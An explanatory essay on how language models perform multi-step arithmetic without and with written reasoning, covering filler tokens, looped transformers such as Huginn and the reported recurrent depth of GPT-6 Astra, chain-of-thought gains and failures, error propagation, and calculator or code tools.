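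Later models do benefit from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt with showing this for several Claude and Gemini models. With 300 counting tokens before the answer, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three dependent look-ups rose from 18% to 34%. The gain on mathematics is smaller. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45% of a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems, and 51% when the prompt includes a count to 300. Strings of dots and dummy Latin text work about as well as counting. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, the same model solves 90.6%, so filler provides only about an eighth of the gain from written steps.

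Repeating the question five times also brings Opus 4.5 to 51%, and in weaker models such as Qwen3 235B, repetition works more reliably than filler. This may be because a transformer processes each token using only the text before it, so the vector for a number can draw on the whole question only from the second copy onward. Repetition still adds no serial depth. The models that benefit from repetition can directly solve problems that would take a person about 1.3 times as long as those they can solve without it.

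Brauer and colleagues tested how filler affects arithmetic in two large open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| The sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| A letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
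| A system of equations | *ab* = 51, *da* = 2*ab* − 21; find 3*da* − 79 | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Pfau and colleagues had expected adding whole numbers to be too simple for filler to help large models, but these results suggest otherwise. However, a Qwen3 model of similar size gained a little on the letter questions and nothing on addition.

The equations are the most informative task because each value depends on the one before. Starting from 51, the model must compute 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. Filler adds no layers for these sequential steps, yet it nearly doubled both models' accuracy. The models therefore had enough layers for the many problems that filler corrected, but could not use them reliably when all the work had to happen at a few positions.

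Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at the dots by applying a model's final output step to vectors from its middle layers, which shows the token each vector would most likely produce. When DeepSeek V3 adds numbers from two facts, the first number appears at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appears in the last layers, just before the answer. When the answer is wrong, both numbers still appear but the sum does not, so the model has recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

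They also compared filler dots with written steps on the equations. With dots, the intermediate values appear across the layers in the same order as when the model answers immediately, but they are spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appears just before the token where the model writes it. This matches the theory that dots widen a single pass through the model, while written steps start new passes.

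The last test by Brauer and colleagues shows that the model uses what it computes at the dots. A transformer stores activations for every position and layer in its KV cache, and later positions access them through attention. The researchers copied the stored activations at the dots from one problem into another that asked for a different fact plus the same number. After the copy, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

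Extra computation without content thus explains part of the benefit of a chain of thought, but only a small part on the competition problems. On strictly ordered chains of rotations, He and colleagues found no benefit, and the networks' performance fell to chance when meaningless text replaced the finished chain. However, those networks had not been trained to use filler, so the result is less conclusive than it looks.

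### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends each token's vector through some of its layers more than once before it produces the next token. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a four-layer network runs layers 2 and 3 three times, so a vector passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The network stores the weights of four layers but has the depth of eight. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes a larger model from 2026, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs all 22 of its layers twice and so has a depth of 44 layers.

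In the small example, a sum first computed in layer 3 is available to layer 2 in the next loop. An ordinary transformer would have to write the sum down to get the same effect. If the looped layers have learned to carry out one step of an iterated computation, five loops carry out five steps in a single forward pass. Redwood Research therefore calculates a looped transformer's serial depth by multiplying the depth of one loop by the number of loops. A fixed number of loops still limits how long a serial calculation can be, but the limit is higher than without looping.

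A loop returns a whole vector to the earlier layers, and that vector can hold much more information than one token. But without a written token to set an exact value, small errors in arithmetic can grow from loop to loop.

Looping mainly saves memory, because the network stores fewer weights. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That seems too high as a general figure. Raschka explains that passing through 44 layers takes about the same computation whether or not the weights repeat. He cites a study of one looped design that estimated training savings of 6.8% to 18%.

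### Loops on addition and word problems

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of looping on arithmetic by comparing small transformers that differed only in how many times they ran their layers. They trained the transformers to add up to 32 three-digit numbers, using only questions and answers, such as 315 + 120 + 045 + 824 = 1304. The table shows the percentage of correct totals.

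| Network | 8 numbers | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 layer, run once | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 layer, run 12 times | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| 2 layers, run once | 85.8 | 71.5 | 49.3 | 38.8 |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 100 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| 3 layers, run once | 97.2 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 60.7 |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 100 | 99.1 | 97.0 | 96.6 |

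The two one-layer networks have the same number of weights, but the looped one is almost perfect and the other fails completely, so the gain here clearly comes from looping. The network with 12 different layers does the same amount of computation as the looped ones and is only slightly better. This task evidently needs depth far more than additional weights.

Another of their tasks used sequences of 256 letters. The network had to find the previous occurrence of the last letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat this hop up to 32 times. On 32 hops, a single layer scored 49.0% when run once and 99.5% when run six times. It is unlikely to have made 32 hops one at a time in six runs, so it presumably merged neighbouring hops, as a network can merge the steps of an arithmetic chain. Merging 32 hops in pairs takes five rounds.

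The third task consisted of word problems reduced to equations, with all arithmetic modulo 7 and at most four levels of dependent steps. A single layer scored 24.5% when run once, 52.3% when run twice, 69.9% when run four times and 73.2% when run eight times. A network with eight different layers also scored 73.2%. The gains shrank once the network was roughly as deep as the problems, so the remaining errors must have a cause other than insufficient depth.

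Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary text. On a collection of word problems, a 24-layer model solved 29.3% and a 12-layer model solved 26.7%. A 12-layer model that ran its layers twice solved 34.3%, although it was worse at predicting text than the 24-layer model (a perplexity of 7.90, compared with 7.40). Lower perplexity therefore does not always mean better arithmetic when the architecture changes. However, another 12-layer model with the same depth, which looped only its middle layers, solved just 28.3%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

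One of their experiments suggests that depth is only part of the explanation. They trained a 24-layer model without loops, but added a term to the training objective that pushed each block of four layers towards the same weights as the next. Its score on word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, while its perplexity barely changed. Other block sizes gave smaller gains. Since the depth was 24 layers in every case, the improvement must come from encouraging the network to repeat similar operations during training. Looping also forces a network to repeat its operations, so some of the benefit of looping may come from how it affects what the network learns.

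McLeish and colleagues' looped networks beat standard ones on long additions, but the looped networks also received the question again at every layer, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

### Looking for steps inside Huginn's loops

Saunshi and colleagues' small networks had practised giving direct answers to the very task they were tested on. A general-purpose looped model has to find a use for its loops while learning to predict text. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, is one of the few in which researchers have examined this. It has two opening layers, four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers, so with *r* loops a vector passes through

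2 + 4*r* + 2

layers. Its developers varied *r* at random during training, and anyone who runs the model can choose a value.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, asked Huginn for immediate answers to problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. With 16 loops, or 68 layers in total, Huginn got only 19% right.

Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results. If Huginn worked out 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, its vectors should rank 6 above 7 in the early loops and 7 above 6 in later ones. They selected 67 problems that Huginn had solved and that had one-digit results, and tracked how highly the model ranked both numbers after each loop. Both rose quickly within the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead of the intermediate one. In most examples, the two swapped order around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model revises its answer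 using the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues did not pursue this.

The absence of clear steps is weak evidence against step-by-step calculation, because the results depended heavily on the decoding method. After the fourth repeated layer, one method produced words such as "friendships" and "unity", while another produced digits from the same vectors. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may calculate step by step in a form their methods cannot detect.

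Their accuracy figures are more convincing. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K word problems directly, it scored 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256, where each vector passes through 1,028 layers. With 64 loops and written steps, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. Loops are therefore no substitute for a chain of thought in this model. This is compatible with the depth view that a long calculation needs enough layers, since a network that has them may still not learn to use them. But it shows that adding depth without suitable training can barely improve accuracy.

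### What is known about Astra

In early September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Kahn treats the report as fact and writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. Raschka, writing the week after the release, considers looping highly likely but says nobody has officially confirmed it.

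In a public reply to this story, which he called confused, Pachocki said the depth of OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That could describe a looped model or an ordinary one with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth either, so outsiders cannot use his statement to calculate the current models' depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) guesses that Astra runs three or four loops.

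Even a factor of two could matter a lot. That essay cites an estimate from open-weight models that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do directly. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply task length by about six, since 2 is roughly 1.3^2.6 and 2^2.6 is about 6. This could account for much of Astra's jump in direct-answer ability. According to the essay, however, the estimate has several confounders, and repeated layers presumably help less than new ones.

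*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, which reports the questions about elements and airports, suggests why looping might be especially useful for recall. If a transformer stores capitals in its early layers and identifies a country only in a later one, it can't go back to look up the capital. A looped transformer runs the early layers again, so it can try the lookup again. This fits an experiment by Biran and colleagues in which copying vectors back into earlier layers corrected up to 66% of wrong answers, according to Brauer and colleagues. Astra is also much better than earlier models at tasks that require serial reasoning, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, although it still fails most of the hash problems. None of this shows that looping caused the improvement.

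Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection to Pachocki's statement, that a developer could train a looped model to work with many loops, run it with only a few for now, and increase the number later. Huginn shows that a model can have an adjustable number of loops, but also that increasing the number does not necessarily help.

The most technical dispute concerns the KV cache. In Nanbeige, each loop has its own cache and reads only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens, so no result moves from a later loop back to an earlier one. A developer can save memory by letting loops share caches. If a model runs ten loops but has only five caches, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. At the next token, loop 1 reads loop 6's result from the previous token, and the calculation can continue from there. Each new token extends the longest chain of calculation by about five loops, so after 100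 tokens it could be about 500 loops long, even though each token goes through only ten.

In a model of this kind, filler tokens would lengthen a serial calculation, which they cannot do in an ordinary transformer. One could then infer little about the depth of a whole response from a limit on depth per token. Huginn's developers describe a sharing scheme that works this way. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing, which halved the size of the cache but made the model perform worse, so they kept the stores separate. Pachocki's statement does not specify how Astra stores its activations or whether the factor of two applies to one token or to a full response.

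Informal tests show that Astra is unusually good at long calculations without written steps. The problems give starting values for four variables and then a random series of assignments, such as *b* = *b* − *d* followed by *d* = *a* + 1, and ask for one final value. With zero hidden reasoning tokens, the longest series Astra could solve half the time was about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The tester noticed that Astra could predict some results without carrying out every step, because operations such as division make certain values more likely. With operations that avoid this problem, all the models did worse, but Astra could still solve series about three times as long as the others could.

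Chain length need not rise in proportion to depth, so greater depth could help explain Astra's sevenfold increase over GPT-4 even though Astra is at most twice as deep. In He and colleagues' small networks, doubling the layers nearly quadrupled the number of rotations they could combine. Astra also benefits from more than three years of progress in training since GPT-4. Shared storage between loops is another possible explanation, and the tests cannot distinguish among the three. To do that, someone would have to run Astra on the same problems with different numbers of loops, as Lu and colleagues did with Huginn, and only OpenAI has the access needed.

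## When written steps are unnecessary or not enough

Even if a model solves more problems with a chain of thought, it may not need one, because better training or a calculator might have brought the same gain. Written steps can also fail, because a model may write a step that has no effect on its answer or carry an early mistake through every later line.

### Which problems gained from a chain of thought

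Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found that a chain of thought helped mainly on symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, though by then many researchers assumed that it improves almost any kind of reasoning. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons between a chain of thought and direct answers. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

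They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but there was almost no gain on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Sorting questions this way is crude, but an equals sign in the response is fairly direct evidence that the model was calculating.

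These comparisons show where a chain of thought helped, but helping is need only in the weakest sense. Sprague and colleagues also point out that a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, so a fair test would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts. This objection matters less for hard arithmetic, because combining wrong products does not yield the right one and filler tokens recover only part of the gain from a chain of thought.

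Written steps helped the models that Sprague and colleagues tested mainly with carrying out a plan. The researchers separated planning from execution by having each model first turn a word problem into a short Python program. They then compared three ways of getting the result: the model stated it at once, the model worked through the program in writing, or a Python interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, models gained little from having the program if they answered at once. They did much better when they worked through it in writing, and the interpreter usually did best.

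The interpreter did more than the calculator that Wei and colleagues tested, which helps explain why their calculator barely raised the largest PaLM model's score. Their calculator only corrected the arithmetic in a chain of thought that the model had already written, and the model still used that chain to keep track of the intermediate results, whereas the interpreter also did that work. Sprague and colleagues also included a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, where a calculator has more errors to correct.

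Their models wrote out steps because they were prompted to, whereas reasoning models are trained to. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that the strongest open models now reason by default, and that OpenAI lets users set a model's reasoning effort and charges them for the reasoning tokens. On 500 of the hardest MATH questions, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models made far fewer errors than other models but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question.

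### When longer reasoning adds little

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers, division and finding a median. A program generated new problems with whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and lists of up to 64 numbers. The table compares some standard models with versions trained to reason at length. The last column gives accuracy when the experimenters cut off every response at 1,024 tokens.

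| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Accuracy with the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 78.9 | 379 | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2 | 6,066 | 53.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 69.5 | 6,781 | 44.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.6 | 292 | – |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2 | 3,172 | 40.5 |

Phi-4-reasoning wrote 16 times as much as Phi-4 and got fewer answers right. Phi-4 also worked step by step, so this compares long working with short working, not with direct answers. To add eight numbers, for example, Phi-4 used 272 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning used 4,837. The smaller Phi-4-mini, by contrast, gained more than 15 points from training in long reasoning.

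Scores under the token limit are low partly because a response that is cut off midway may contain no answer. Phi-4-reasoning's responses averaged 1,014 tokens under the limit, so nearly all must have reached it or come close. More than half were still correct, which suggests the model had often reached the right answer and kept writing.

Formatting also affects these scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% in the main comparison, where it followed the required answer format only 63% of the time. In another test by Srivastava and colleagues, it scored 92% with its reasoning disabled. Formatting explains little of the gap between Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning, since both used the right format more than 96% of the time.

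Srivastava and colleagues stress that models with an effort setting gain little accuracy above the "low" level. GPT-5 scored 96% at low effort and 97% at medium and high. The gains from minimal to low effort were much larger, from 84% to 96% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 93% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. On tasks this easy, a little reasoning provided most of the benefit. It is hard to say how much reasoning the models did at low effort, because their token counts appear to leave out hidden reasoning. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that the benefit of longer reasoning also shrinks as problems become more complex, so it seems to be greatest at intermediate difficulty.

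### How a step can contribute nothing

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.2, with its hidden reasoning turned off, deciding whether a list of 25 ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros. In one response, the model wrote that counting the ones gave 13, so it answered incorrectly. In another, it listed the positions of the ones, counted 12 and answered correctly.

The model had to produce the number 13 in a single forward pass, with none of the counting written down, so the sentence containing it was a direct answer even though it appeared within a chain of thought. Listing the positions divides the count into small parts that the model can read back.

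A step may also come too late to help. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' examples, o3-mini finds the largest of five numbers, 89, in its first few lines, then rechecks it for more than a thousand tokens. They sorted about 5,000 responses by hand and found repeated checking in 41% of those from Phi-4-reasoning. Only 16% of its responses had useful intermediate steps, compared with 89% of Phi-4's. A check that finds no mistake doesn't improve the answer, but that is easier to see in hindsight, and the same habit may correct a mistake in another answer.

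Finally, a model may write sound steps and not use them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one model's written reasoning, found that the final answer did not always follow from the chain of thought. Correct chains also tended to be shorter than incorrect ones. A hard problem can lead to both a long chain and a wrong answer, so this pattern doesn't mean that length causes errors.

### How one wrong result spoils the rest

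To multiply 47 × 86 in steps, a model should write 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, then add them to get 4,042. If it writes 292 instead of 282, it will get 4,052 even if it adds correctly. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) call the 292 a local error and the 4,052 a propagation error. In the models they tested in early 2023, propagation errors were usually more common than local errors.

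At that time, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly in 59% of cases and ChatGPT in 55%. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest products to nearly zero on the largest, where both factors had five digits. Prompts with examples of written steps improved the results, but this gain disappeared as the numbers grew.

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on multiplication. They trained one version on about 1.8 million questions with only the answers, covering multiplications with at most nine partial products. They trained another on complete written working for multiplications of up to three digits by two. Both did very well on new problems of the sizes they had trained on and failed on larger ones. They spent $50,000 continuing the answer-only training and $40,000 continuing the training on written working, long after accuracy had stopped rising, and the models still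 could not handle larger numbers.

Models did not always get their answers from the steps they wrote. When a model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number without having trained on that size, its steps contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many such products, with their answers, in its original training text.

They also argue that long calculations must fail. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step, and returns to the correct value by luck with probability at most *c* after a mistake. If *s*ₙ is the probability that the result is correct after *n* steps, then

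*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − *ε* − *c*) *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*,

and this upper limit falls towards *c*/(*c* + *ε*) as the calculation gets longer. With *ε* = 1% and *c* = 0.1%, the model would eventually be right only about 9% of the time. (With *c* = 0, this is the reasoning behind the horizon formula for long running sums.)

The argument assumes that the model never checks for mistakes. If it checks each step and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to 90%. Checks that are mostly wasted on a sum of eight numbers can therefore make a much longer calculation far more likely to be correct.

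Reasoning models now score far higher than models did in 2023. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Yuntian Deng, whose group developed the method of gradually removing written steps, said that OpenAI's o1 had trouble with numbers of more than nine digits, while GPT-4o struggled with four. In *Sketchpad* (2026), Mohsenvand gave ten models 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207, and all three got every product right. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers involves 400 partial products, so these models must either make almost no mistakes or correct the ones they make.

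The three models made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A Python script would have added those exactly, so the models probably did at least these sums in text. GPT-4 often got three-digit products wrong. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve more than 90% of them without written steps, but frontier models still cannot solve five-digit products this way.

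Written steps are not always enough for weaker models, and can lower their scores. Five open-weight models in Mohsenvand's test solved between 149 and 199 problems, and failed mostly because they reached the 32,768-token limit before finishing. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 problems without a chain of thought and only 3 with one. Written reasoning similarly lowered the scores of the smallest models in 2022.

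Models also have to perform each operation reliably, and knowing the overall procedure is evidently not enough. In base 7, long multiplication follows the same procedure as in base 10 but uses a different multiplication table. For example, 4 × 5 is written 26, meaning two sevens and six. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each problem. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed every attempt on 6% of the three-digit base-7 products and 74% of the four-digit ones, whereas the models solved every base-10 addition at least once.

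Models can, however, succeed on problems larger than those they were trained on. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba and LSTM networks, which are not transformers, to add numbers of up to five digits step by step using an external tool. The networks then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Mohsenvand got a similar result with Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that had solved only 3 problems with a chain of thought. After extra training, it processed just three cells of a digit grid at each step, while an ordinary program moved it around the grid and recorded its output. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 took 56 steps.

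This version solved all 220 problems. The model could encounter only 2,446 different views of the grid, so Mohsenvand tested every one and proved that success on all of them guarantees correct steps at any length, as long as the ordinary program around the model is correct. No finite set of tests can give such a guarantee when each step can also read the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought. Much of the difficulty in long written calculations therefore seems to be finding the right digits and keeping one's place. In Mohsenvand's system, the program does both, so the result doesn't show that the small model could have done them alone.

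### Using a calculator instead

A calculator or a short program avoids both the long working and the errors in it. The table compares the three methods for a hard multiplication. The first two rows give GPT-5's results at minimal and maximal reasoning in Kreitner and colleagues' test. The token count in the third row is a rough estimate for a model that enters the problem, receives the product and copies it.

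| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 14.2% | 21 | The network can calculate or recall the product |
| Written steps | 97.8% | 8,749 | The model can carry out a method reliably in text |
| Calculator or code | Exact if the model enters and copies the numbers correctly | About 50 | The model can recognise the operation and use the tool |

In practice, models with tools often still reason at length in text. Srivastava and colleagues gave twelve models a calculator and ways to run code for their simple tasks. The models kept reasoning in text while also using the tools, and all of them used more tokens than before. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 97.3% to 99.2% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 74.8% to 89.7%, but Phi-4-reasoning gained only about two points and averaged 8,234 tokens per problem. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning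 models on diverse tasks* (2025) instead compared models that were given code with separate reasoning models, and the models with code used fewer tokens on most tasks.

Models also make mistakes when they use tools. Small models in Srivastava and colleagues' test often entered incomplete expressions, such as "45 \* 67 \* 89 \*", or chose a calculator for a task that needed a program. Larger models more often wrote a program that ran but did the wrong thing, such as sorting a list in descending order instead of ascending. Tools raised accuracy by 20 to 35 points on two harder puzzles, but accuracy fell by 23 to 37 points when the puzzles became larger. A correct program would have worked at either size, given enough time to run.

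A model with a calculator does not need a chain of thought to find a single product such as 48,213 × 7,096. It copies the two numbers and the operation into the tool, which does the multiplication outside the network. Even a model that could not multiply 3 by 4 would get the same result, so the correct answer is no evidence that the network has enough layers or has learned a method. Without the calculator, the model can only use whatever ability it has to multiply directly or in written steps.

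A calculator replaces less of the chain of thought in a word problem than in plain arithmetic, because the model still has to work out which numbers to combine and in what order. If the model writes a program to do this, the program is itself a series of written steps, but the interpreter calculates the intermediate results. Code can therefore carry out a long serial calculation that the network could not complete in one pass, though the model may still need to write out the plan.
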